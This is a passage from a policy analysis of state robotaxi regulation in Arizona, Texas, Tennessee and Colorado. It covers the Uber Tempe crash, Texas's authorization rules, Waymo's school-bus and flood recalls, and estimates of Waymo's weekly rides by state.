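On 18 March 2018, 17 days after Ducey's second order, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. A safety driver was at the wheel.

The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The safety driver could still have intervened, but she was distracted by her phone, which the board named as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's impaired crossing and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated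 vehicle testing".

Eight days after the crash, Ducey directed the transport department to suspend Uber's testing. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Fortune, 2018). Uber had already stopped its test cars in every city, so the suspension mainly prevented it from starting again in Arizona. Uber closed the Arizona programme in May and dismissed 300 test drivers (Fortune, 2018).

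Arizona's rules for other companies were unchanged when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, so those companies could still test there exactly as Uber had. In October 2018 Ducey had ordered the creation of the Institute of Automated Mobility to study the technology and advise on policy. His chief of staff, Kirk Adams, told the Arizona Daily Star that the state had not been wrong to allow testing.

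The board recommended that Arizona require an application from every company testing automated cars. Each application would explain how the company planned to prevent crashes and keep its safety drivers attentive, and a group of experts would evaluate it before the state issued a permit. The 2021 statute contains neither measure and, for a car with a person at the wheel, requires only a licensed driver who is able to take over. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists no closing date for either recommendation to Arizona, but it does list one for the parallel recommendation to the national association of motor vehicle administrators.

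Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, reacted differently, publishing testing guidance in July 2018. Members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and the transport department asked each for more documents or clarification before granting one.

The Tempe case is an imperfect guide to how Arizona would treat a robotaxi company, because the car had a human driver and Ducey's terms for empty cars did not apply to it. It does show that the state could stop one company within days without changing its rules. Doing so may have been harder since 2021. Apart from the order it can issue over missing documents and separate rules for commercial trucks, the department can now restrict an autonomous car on safety grounds only under the statute's enforcement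 section, reproduced in Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025).

Under that section, the department must first have evidence that a car is likely to be in unsafe mechanical condition and to endanger people. It then asks the company for information, considers the answer, and sends a notice that gives the company time to certify that it has fixed the problem. The department can suspend the car's registration only if the company fails to certify or certifies falsely, and it must lift the suspension if the company later submits the certification. The section has no emergency procedure, so a suspension like Uber's would probably have to begin with a request for information.

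### The arguments for and against Arizona's approach

Supporters value the speed and predictability of this system. Norman (2025) makes this case in *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona’s Free-Market Fast Lane*, written for the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix. Norman argues that a state should allow new technology by default and that those who want restrictions should have to justify them. Norman also argues that companies need one set of rules across a state because separate permits and operating hours in each city would be unworkable and expensive. Norman counts Arizona's minimal data reporting among the system's benefits.

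For an established company, the difference between Arizona and California is smaller than Norman suggests. Norman cites a wait of more than two years in California, where several agencies are involved, but the CPUC decided each of Waymo's filings within eight months. The Phoenix launch also shows that a company may not be ready when it gets its permit. A newcomer would gain more from Arizona's system because it could skip California's test mileage.

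The safety evidence in the paper comes from Waymo. Over more than 20 million miles in the Phoenix area up to September 2024, its cars had 81% fewer crashes that set off an airbag than average human drivers, and 78% fewer that caused injuries. These are good results for Waymo's driving, but they are little evidence about the rules. Safety in a state that relies on self-certification depends heavily on which companies operate there, and Uber tested in the same metropolitan area under similarly light rules with a much weaker system and poor supervision.

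Critics object that nobody checks the company's claims before launch. Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the NTSB, called the lack of regulation a "major failing" by both the federal government and Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. However, the NTSB acknowledged in its 2019 report that no comprehensive study had measured how well state regulations worked.

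The complaint about data is easier to support. Arizona learns about crashes from federal reports but does not collect mileage, so it must rely on the company to calculate a crash rate. Norman replies that the department can demand data when cars perform unsafely. But under the statute, the department needs evidence of a problem before it can ask.

Some Arizona legislators tried to change the law with a 2025 bill that did not become law. It would have barred driverless cars from carrying paying passengers, according to LegiPlex's bill-tracker summary, *Arizona Senate Bill SB1466* (2025).

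The Arizona Legislature's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026), a bill introduced in January 2026, would bring the state's rules much closer to California's. The transport department would have to approve each company's operational design domain and service area, and each company would need $5 million in insurance. Companies would report their miles, collisions and near misses every quarter, and tell the state within ten days about any software update that materially changed how their cars behaved. Before expanding its territory, a company would have to publish test results on how its cars deal with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and an independent assessor would review the results. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

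The bill would take effect only after 31 December 2026. FastDemocracy's *SB 1417* (2026) lists a second reading in the Senate on 28 January as the last action, and it is unclear whether the bill went any further.

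## How did Texas move from no permit to a required authorization?

From September 2017, Texas law, much like Arizona's, let companies run driverless cars anywhere in the state without government approval. Waymo opened in all four of its Texas cities under that law. Since 28 May 2026, companies that carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver have needed an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The change mainly gave the state a way to stop a service. It did little to restrict who may start one, because the department must approve any complete application.

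### The 2017 law

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* (2017) allowed automated cars on public roads whether or not anyone was inside. Each car had to be able to obey traffic law, comply with federal law and safety standards, and have a recording device, a Texas title and registration, and the ordinary minimum insurance. The company did not have to file a statement that it met these conditions. The owner of the driving system counted as the operator for traffic offences. The act also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules.

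The Senate passed the bill 31–0 and the House 137–1. Waymo and General Motors testified in favour and nobody testified against, according to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017). Supporters wanted clear rules that would let companies plan their testing. Some opponents feared that any rules might hold back a young technology and preferred to leave its development to the market. Others wanted higher insurance minimums, because a small company that fitted its own system to ordinary cars might not be able to pay for the damage it caused. Supporters answered that a driverless car would do no more damage than one with a human driver.

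Waymo opened service in its three newest Texas cities on 24 February 2026, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). The last of the rules for the new authorization took effect three days later, and companies then had 90 days to comply.

### Why the legislature acted

The Texas legislature gave the bill its final vote on 30 May 2025, months before Waymo cars began passing school buses in Austin and nine months before one blocked an ambulance there. The 2025 law was therefore not a response to those incidents, although EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents it as one.

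The bill's official statement of purpose does not mention robotaxis. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill's author wanted trucking companies to be able to install safety equipment without turning their independent contractors into employees. The Senate first passed the bill 30–1 in April, and the House amended it before passing it 96–42 in May, so the House may have added the robotaxi provisions.

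Legislators had earlier incidents to consider because Austin had logged problems with self-driving cars since 2023. Tesla was also preparing to launch in the city. Democratic lawmakers wrote to Tesla in June to ask how it would comply with safety rules, InsideEVs reported, but the legislature had already voted by then, so the letter can't explain the vote. The governor signed the bill shortly after the letter.

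### What a company must file

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires an authorization for any company that uses Level 4 or 5 vehicles to carry passengers or property commercially without a human driver. People who own such a vehicle for personal use do not need an authorization, nor do companies that keep a human driver in the vehicle.

The applicant gives its contact details, describes its vehicles and signs a statement that each one:

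- can obey Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including safety standards;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
- has the insurance the law requires for its type and use.

The 2025 act applies the insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to automated cars, in addition to the ordinary Texas minimums. Smith's survey lists only those minimums, so it understates the insurance condition.

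The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach a support specialist who is on duty whenever the cars are running, how to move and tow a car safely, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) publishes 18 such plans from 16 companies, including Waymo. The act does not require DPS to approve the plans.

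TxDMV "shall approve" a complete application. The act does not require test miles, a safety case or a map of the service area. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* confirms that the authorization is free and does not expire. The company must report material changes within 30 days and can add or remove cars through an online account.

| | 2017 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before commercial driverless service | None | TxDMV authorization |
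| What the company files | Nothing | Vehicle details, a signed statement and an emergency plan |
| Safe stop after a system failure | Part of the definition of an automated driving system | A condition the company certifies |
| Who gets a traffic ticket | Owner of the driving system | Authorization holder |
| Power to suspend a service | None | TxDMV, after notice and time to fix the problem |
| City rules on automated driving | Barred | Barred |

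A company that operates commercially without authorization commits a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

Like Arizona, Texas places robotaxi networks under its ride-hailing law, except for provisions that make sense only for human drivers. The 2025 act also exempts robotaxis from the four-door requirement and their operators from the ride-hailing law's accessibility pilot programme.

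### Waymo's authorization

TxDMV took most of a year to write the rules. Its board proposed them in July 2025, and the governor's office reviewed parts of them because an application requirement can keep competitors out of a market. Gunnels (2025) approved those parts for the office that September in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*. The office had invited public comments for 30 days and received none.

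TxDMV announced on 21 April 2026 that it was accepting applications. Waymo received its authorization on 5 May, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a third-party copy of the state's records. If Waymo applied after the announcement, it waited no more than two weeks, about as long as it waited for its Arizona ride-hailing permit in 2018.

The date also shows how little the department had to consider. On 20 April, the day before the announcement, a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo decided on 24 April to recall the driving software and filed its recall report with NHTSA on 6 May, the day after Texas authorized it. Even if TxDMV had known all the details, the act would not have allowed it to delay a complete application while Waymo developed a permanent fix.

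When the requirement took effect on 28 May, Waymo had 577 registered vehicles in Texas and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). By 1 September, Waymo's fleet had grown by more than a quarter, to 736.

### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until it finishes loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it.

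NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus and should move on.

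Waymo knew of a first case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and it installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It reported the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The Austin school district had asked for quicker action in a November letter to Waymo, which listed 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). A school police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo refused the district's request. The district could ticket Waymo but could not order it off the road. It had issued 25 tickets by March 2026, and Waymo paid each one on time.

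The official, Travis Pickford, contrasted Waymo with human drivers, who he said tend not to reoffend after a ticket. This criticism is fair, although a human driver can change their behaviour the next morning, while Waymo had to find the fault, write new software and test it. It could then correct every car within two weeks.

The November software fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a query to a remote employee in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including five ordinary passenger cars. Their drivers were plainly breaking the law too. But the Waymo had stopped correctly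 and drove on because of the employee's mistake, which the software fix did not address.

NHTSA returned to the school bus violations in November 2026 with a recall query, an investigation into whether a company's remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

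### A blocked ambulance and a flooded road

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo blocked the street as an ambulance tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a garage within two minutes of arriving. Emergency officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay did not significantly affect patient care or the wider response.

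Austin's emergency crews already had training and a procedure for moving the cars, but officials in Dallas, where Waymo had opened the week before, told the Tribune they were still working out their protocols. The emergency plan in the 2025 law addresses this gap, but it helps only after a car is in the way. In *Texas Testbed* (2026), an Austin Fire official told Axios that first responders should have more authority to take control of the vehicles. Axios (2026) reported that by July the head of NHTSA was warning the whole industry about "a disturbing trend" of automated cars obstructing emergency crews.

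By March Austin had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars from all companies since 2023, including blocked traffic, near misses and cars that ignored police directions. The city recorded only two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, when the surrounding county had 15,872 crashes of all kinds. NHTSA reported a higher number for the city, just under two dozen. Without the miles driven, neither count is much use for comparing safety, and Waymo had not yet opened to the public in Austin.

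The San Antonio flood was potentially more dangerous. An empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood carried the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo temporarily suspended service in the city (TTNews, 2026).

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo changed its maps and weather rules on the day of the incident to keep the cars away from faster roads that might flood. This interim measure narrowed the operational design domain, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

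### How Texas can suspend an authorization

The state could not use its new powers to act on any of these incidents at the time, because those powers applied only from 28 May 2026. The law now gives TxDMV two grounds for acting against a company.

If a company fails to update its documents or ignores a request for current ones, TxDMV can suspend or revoke its authorization immediately. The department must restore it promptly once the documents arrive.

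Dangerous driving takes longer to deal with. TxDMV must determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation endangers the public. The act defines that danger as driving that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The process then runs as follows:

1. TxDMV sends the company a notice with its evidence, the penalty it intends to impose, and a reasonable period in which to fix the problem.
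2. The company can avoid the penalty by correcting the problem and certifying that it has done so. It must explain how, for example by describing changes to the software.
3. If the company does not do this in time, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization.
4. The company has 10 days to request a review, and TxDMV has 10 days to complete it. The penalty takes effect only once the decision is final.
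5. The company then has another 10 days to request a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings. If that office does not hold the hearing within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

A company that requests a review can therefore keep its cars running for up to 20 days after TxDMV decides to suspend it, on top of the time it had to fix the problem. The act has no emergency procedure for a car that poses an immediate danger. It also refers throughout to "the vehicle", which leaves some doubt about how TxDMV would handle a software fault shared by an entire fleet.

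Anyone can submit a complaint through the state's online vehicle lookup page, which also shows whether a company has an authorization. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced the service on 2 June. The department wants reports of driving that could cause serious injury or death, and says it is unlikely to act on reports of less dangerous driving. State and local police remain responsible for traffic violations. The act does not require companies to report their mileage, stalled cars or near misses to TxDMV, so the department depends heavily on complaints, police and federal data.

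These powers probably would not have changed much in the three cases. The blocked ambulance probably would not have met the threshold, given what emergency officials said about the delay. The flood could well have met it, because a passenger might have been in the car. But Waymo restricted its operations the same day and could have certified a correction before TxDMV finished a notice.

The school-bus violations are the best candidate. They went on for months, and in one a Waymo started moving while a student was crossing the street. A notice in October 2025 might have pressured Waymo to accept the district's request for a pause. It might equally have ended in November with Waymo certifying that the software fix was complete. Waymo could have done so in good faith, and its cars would still have passed more buses that winter.

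### Whether Texas has used its powers

Texas does not appear to have suspended or restricted Waymo. On 1 September 2026, Waymo's authorization was active and the state listed no closed complaints against it, though complaints still under investigation would not appear in that count.

Three months is a short time to judge a new power, and schools were closed for much of it. A more recent event suggests that Texas has so far had less influence than California on Waymo's operations in Texas. Weaver (2026), in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, reported that Waymo suspended these rides in every market after the California DMV acted over two freeway incidents in November 2026. The suspension included Texas, where it was Waymo's own decision.

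### Closer to Arizona or California

Texas counts as a permit state, like California, but its system is much closer to Arizona's. Texas and Arizona both rely on the company's own statement and a plan for emergency crews, and neither evaluates the driving system as California's DMV does.

Texas differs most from California when a service expands. A Texas authorization, like Arizona's written statement, is not tied to a territory, so Waymo could open in a fifth Texas city without a new state decision.

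Texas and Arizona also handle dangerous cars similarly, giving the company time to certify a correction before they impose a penalty. Unlike Arizona, Texas can send its notice without first asking the company for information. But most of the problems in Austin's log would probably fall below Texas's high threshold of serious bodily injury.

The authorization gives Texas more oversight than self-certification alone. The state knows which companies are operating and how many cars each has, and a company that ignores the process risks prosecution. The public can look up an operator and complain to an agency with the power to suspend it, whereas Austin's transport staff could only collect reports and pass them to the companies. These tools are useful against a careless or uncooperative operator, but weaker against a company like Waymo, which files its documents, pays its tickets and sincerely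 believes that it has fixed the fault.

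## How far do state rules explain the 500,000 rides?

State rules explain where Waymo could carry paying riders much better than they explain how many it carried. In March 2026, about 60% of its rides were in California, which had the strictest rules of the five states. The four cities where service opened in February, all in states that did not yet require a permit for driverless service, probably accounted for less than a tenth of rides.

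### California's share

Waymo announces a national total but does not break it down by state. Only California's share can be worked out from official figures, because the CPUC requires quarterly reports of trips. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, companies can ask to keep parts of these reports confidential. Waymo has requested this for much of the detail, but its monthly totals are largely public.

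Platform Aeronaut, which compiles the filings, gives the following driverless trips for the first quarter of 2026:

- January: 1,322,995
- February: 1,220,485
- March: 1,363,071

The total is 3,906,551 trips over 13 weeks, or about 300,500 a week, which is 60% of 500,000. Other reasonable ways of calculating this give similar results.

| Method | California trips a week | National rides a week | California's share |
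|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, divided by 13 | 300,500 | 500,000 | 60% |
| March only | 307,800 | 500,000 | 62% |
| First quarter, paid trips only | 287,000 | 500,000 | 57% |
| January only | 298,700 | 450,000 | 66% |

The third row corrects for free rides, because the 500,000 includes only paid rides while the California totals include some free ones. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* puts the paid share at 95.5% for the last quarter of 2025, and the correction uses that figure on the assumption that it stayed the same.

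The last row corrects for timing, because Waymo announced the 500,000 rides near the end of the quarter and its average over the three months was probably lower. In its January filing with the CPUC, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. Since that figure is a minimum, 66% is probably a little too high. However, redactions in the 2026 filings may hide some California trips, which would make the true percentage higher.

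### The other four states

That leaves about 200,000 rides a week for Arizona, Texas, Florida and Georgia. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg count of Waymo's cars in each city, which is the best available guide to how those rides were split among the four states. The count dates from September, so the estimates below assume that the fleet was distributed the same way in March. They also assume that cars in the four states were equally busy.

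| State | Estimated rides a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| California | 300,000 | 60% |
| Arizona | 70,000 | 14% |
| Texas | 70,000 | 14% |
| Florida | 35,000 | 7% |
| Georgia | 25,000 | 5% |

Only the California figure comes from trip data. The Texas and Florida estimates are probably too high, and Arizona's too low, because five of the six service areas in Texas and Florida had opened that winter and were still adding cars. The count of Texas cars is also uncertain. Bloomberg's figures add up to about 500, while the state's registry listed 736 Waymo vehicles on the same day, some of which may not have been carrying riders yet.

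The February cities still had small fleets in September, when Dallas had 100 cars, Houston and Orlando had just over 50 each, and San Antonio had a few dozen. If all 250 or so cars had been running in March, and each had given 163 rides a week (the highest plausible national average), they would have supplied about 41,000 rides, or 8% of the 500,000. The real number was probably much lower, because Waymo had fewer cars in those cities in March and admitted only invited riders.

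Waymo's January filing implies a similar limit. If the older areas were already providing more than 450,000 rides, fewer than 50,000 of the 500,000 could have come from the February cities, Miami and any growth elsewhere. This assumes that ridership in the older areas did not fall, which was true at least in California.

### Did lenient rules help indirectly?

Lenient state rules plausibly contributed to Waymo's scale, but these numbers don't fit the simple claim that they produced it. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for them in San Francisco. Its experience in Arizona probably helped it grow in California later, although nobody has measured by how much. The four less restrictive states also accounted for around 40% of the rides, a large share given that Waymo had only recently arrived in most of those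 places.

California's rules also held back few rides in March. Waymo was then waiting for the CPUC to approve Sacramento, San Diego and other new areas, but San Diego had only a few dozen of Waymo's 3,800 or more cars when it opened in September, and Sacramento had still not opened.

The delay cost Waymo some revenue. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that the company could not yet charge Californians for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai. But even after the approval, the Ojai was a small part of the fleet. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported about 300 in commercial service across Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

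California's permits may even have helped Waymo by slowing its competitors. In August 2026, Waymo was the only company that could charge for robotaxi rides in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). Nuro, Tensor, WeRide and Zoox had only pilot permits, which do not allow fares. Zoox started charging that month in Las Vegas instead. The newsletter treats Waymo's permits as a major competitive advantage. They do seem to give it one over other robotaxi companies, but Waymo still had to win its California riders from Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis.

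### Cars and rides per car

The number of rides depends on how many cars Waymo has and how busy they are. Waymo's school bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles. If the fleet had not grown by March, each car averaged about 163 paid rides a week, or 23 a day. The flood recall, filed in early May, covered 3,791 vehicles. With that many cars, the average would have been 132 rides a week, or 19 a day. The true March average was probably in between, unless the recalls included many cars that were not in service.

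At those rates, Waymo needed between 3,000 and 4,000 cars to reach 500,000 rides. Those cars were not supplied under any state's law, and Waymo decided where to send them. Axios reported early in 2026 that more than a third of the fleet was in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The September count shows how unevenly Waymo distributed its cars. The densities below are approximate, because most of the underlying figures are minimums.

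| Area | Cars | Square miles served | Cars per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 2.0 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Miami | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |

Phoenix is the most useful comparison because Waymo has served the public there longest, under some of the lightest rules in the country and over its largest service area. Yet it had fewer than half as many cars there as in the Bay Area. Lenient law and years in service can't explain that difference. Demand probably can, since many people in San Francisco and Los Angeles take short, expensive trips in places where parking is difficult.

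### Weather, mapping and the empty permissive states

The roughly 20 permissive states where Waymo had no paid service in March 2026 included Tennessee, North Carolina, Michigan, Utah and Nebraska.

Weather may explain some of these gaps. Michigan, Utah and Nebraska have snowy winters, while all ten metropolitan areas Waymo served had mild ones. Ars Technica lists good weather among the reasons robotaxi companies have done well in California, along with public enthusiasm for technology and a skilled workforce.

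Weather is a poor explanation for Waymo's absence from North Carolina. Charlotte, Nashville and Detroit were all on the company's list of current and future cities, so it was interested in them but had not reached them yet. Each new city needs months of mapping and validation, then cars and a place to charge and repair them. Axios identified charging and maintenance as possible limits on growth, even where the cars adapted quickly to local streets. No city in Utah or Nebraska was on the list, which suggests that Waymo saw larger or easier markets elsewhere.

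State permission was also only part of the reason Waymo grew within California. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim's peer-reviewed analysis of CPUC data, counts 13.8 million Waymo trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Trips grew by an average of 15% a month, and by as much as 50% in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and dropped its San Francisco waiting list. The expansion needed approval from both state agencies, but Waymo itself decided to end the waiting list, about ten months after the CPUC had allowed paid driverless rides in San Francisco without limiting the number of cars.

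### Tesla in Texas and California

Tesla is a clearer example of how state rules can matter, because it runs a ride service in both Texas and California but can operate without a driver only in Texas.

Levin reported that in March 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service operated only in Austin, and only a limited number of its cars ran without a human safety monitor. Texas authorized the company in May. On 3 September Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, on Austin's streets (Associated Press, *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026).

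In California, an employee sits in the driver's seat of Tesla's cars. Road to Autonomy reported in August that Tesla had no DMV permit for driverless cars and no CPUC permit for autonomous passenger service. Tesla carried passengers under an ordinary charter-party permit, the kind limousine companies use. CPUC official Pat Tsen had said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. Under the charter permit, Tesla also doesn't have to file the quarterly trip reports required of Waymo.

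California's rules, unlike those in Texas, required Tesla to make a case for its system before removing the driver. The rules may not be the only reason Tesla did not do so in California. The company has to apply first, and it may not have been ready or may have preferred to avoid the reporting.

Tesla's robotaxi fleet remained small, however, even in states with lenient rules. When the Texas authorization became mandatory in May, Waymo had almost 14 times as many registered cars in the state as Tesla. In July, Tesla added Tampa and Orlando in Florida, which requires no approval, but Electrek described Tesla's active fleet in September as extremely limited and noted that its growth had flattened in the second quarter.

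### What the rules decide

A state's rules can prevent a robotaxi service, delay its start by months, or determine which companies can compete. California's approvals for new territory and vehicles also affect growth after launch. But once Waymo has permission to operate in a large city, the number of rides depends mainly on its cars, operations and the demand for trips. California's rules would have had a much larger effect on the number of rides if the state had accepted San Francisco's request for fleet growth in fixed steps.

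No published study appears to have measured how state law affects the scale of robotaxi service. Abdelhalim covers only one state and does not test the effect of that state's rules. Comparing states would be difficult because Waymo had service in only five states in March 2026, and only California published trip counts. The direction of cause is also hard to establish. Waymo testified for the 2017 Texas law, so a permissive law may partly reflect a company's existing interest in a state.

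### Progress towards a million rides a week

Waymo's co-chief executive told Bloomberg that the company aimed to reach one million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Levin). Waymo reached 14 cities in September (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026), but in November it still reported only "more than half a million" trips a week (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026).

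That phrase is weak evidence of a plateau, because it would be equally true of 510,000 rides or 900,000. Waymo's public minimums have also been out of date before. In late February, accounts of its launches still gave the figure as more than 400,000, a month after Waymo had reported more than 450,000 to the CPUC. The November statement referred specifically to trips on surface streets, and Waymo made it to reassure people that service was continuing after the freeway ban, not to announce a new total.

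The California data show slower growth but no plateau. Trips there nearly doubled in the year to March 2026. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates about 357,000 rides a week for September, 16% more than in March. The increase was not steady, and rides averaged only about 288,000 a week in July and August. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May and returned to them gradually from the end of July.

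From these figures, Waymo was providing roughly 560,000 rides a week nationally in September if the other states had stayed at their March level of 200,000, or about 630,000 if its cars there were as busy as those in California. Herger's estimate of 4 million a month, or more than 900,000 a week, is too high because it is based on counting all of California's trips as if the Bay Area's cars alone had made them. By November the total may have fallen again, since Waymo had suspended freeway rides in every market.

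The size of the fleet is the main obstacle to the target of a million rides a week. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. With 4,000 cars, each would have to provide 250 rides a week, over 50% more than the highest per-car estimate for March. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions an interim goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. With 8,000 cars, 125 rides per car would be enough, but Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks and find riders for the new cars almost immediately.

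More cars may not bring proportionally more rides. Hubbard found that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but provided 3% fewer rides. Cars had no rider on board for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars may have been positioning for new territory or recovering from the freeway pause. Waymo therefore looks unlikely to reach the million-ride target in 2026, and the loss of the freeways is the only constraint that a state imposed.

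## Which states opened after March 2026, and on what terms?

By mid-September 2026 Waymo had entered three more states: Tennessee, Colorado and Nevada. Tennessee and Colorado let it launch without state approval of its driving system or service area. Nevada required a permit that covers one county and limits fleet size. Waymo also opened in San Diego and Tampa in September, in states where it already had service. Of the two, only San Diego needed a new approval, which the CPUC gave in August.

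### Tennessee

Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act of 2017 lets a car with Level 4 or 5 automation run with nobody in it if the car meets the act's conditions. For liability purposes, the driving system counts as the driver while it is fully engaged and working properly. Running a driverless car that does not meet the conditions is a misdemeanour. Like Georgia and Florida, Tennessee does not require an agency to approve the system first.

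As in those two states, Tennessee's law was years old before Waymo used it. Nashville was not among Waymo's ten areas in March 2026, but a photograph in *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* (Tamburin and Muller, 2026) shows a Waymo carrying visitors through the city's nightlife district on 1 June. By 29 June anyone could ride, according to *Waymo Cars Back On The Road And Accepting Passengers* (Byrom, 2026). The first zone covered 60 square miles, including downtown, Midtown and East Nashville.

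Waymo took at most about three months to go from its first public riders to open access in Nashville, more than five months in Dallas, and almost eight in San Antonio. Neither Tennessee nor Texas regulates that step. The difference came from Waymo's decisions and from local events such as the San Antonio flood.

Waymo's Nashville service kept growing through the autumn. In September, Nashville became the first city where people could call a Waymo through the Lyft app, Tamburin and Muller reported. Waymo started serving the airport in October, according to Akers (2026) in *Waymo Robotaxi Service Expands to BNA*. Later that month, the service area reached about 80 square miles, according to Williams in *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas*. Waymo did not need a new state decision to add the 20 square miles. Residents can report problems with the cars to the city's 311 line,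 and Austin's transport staff similarly collect complaints in their city.

### Colorado

Colorado's law also dates from 2017. Senate Bill 17-213 allows an automated system to drive if it can obey every state and federal law that applies to driving. A company needs approval from the State Patrol and the transport department only if its system cannot do so.

Colorado's 2017 law does not limit a service to a particular area. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (Chuang, 2026) describes the Denver service's boundaries as self-imposed. They include most of Denver and apparently part of Glendale, a small city surrounded by Denver. Sherri Mendez, a State Patrol spokesperson, told Chuang that Waymo only had an agreement to operate in the city of Denver. It is unclear what agreement Mendez meant, because the law does not require one for a car that can obey traffic laws.

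Mendez also said that police can pull over a driverless Waymo but cannot issue a citation, because Colorado law does not count the operating company as a driver. The city can still issue parking tickets. Arizona and Texas closed this enforcement gap by specifying who receives the citation.

The gap could matter if Denver had a problem like Austin's with school buses. The tickets in Austin did not stop the violations, but they created an official record that the school district and federal investigators could use. Colorado police would have to document such violations another way.

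#### The permit to carry passengers

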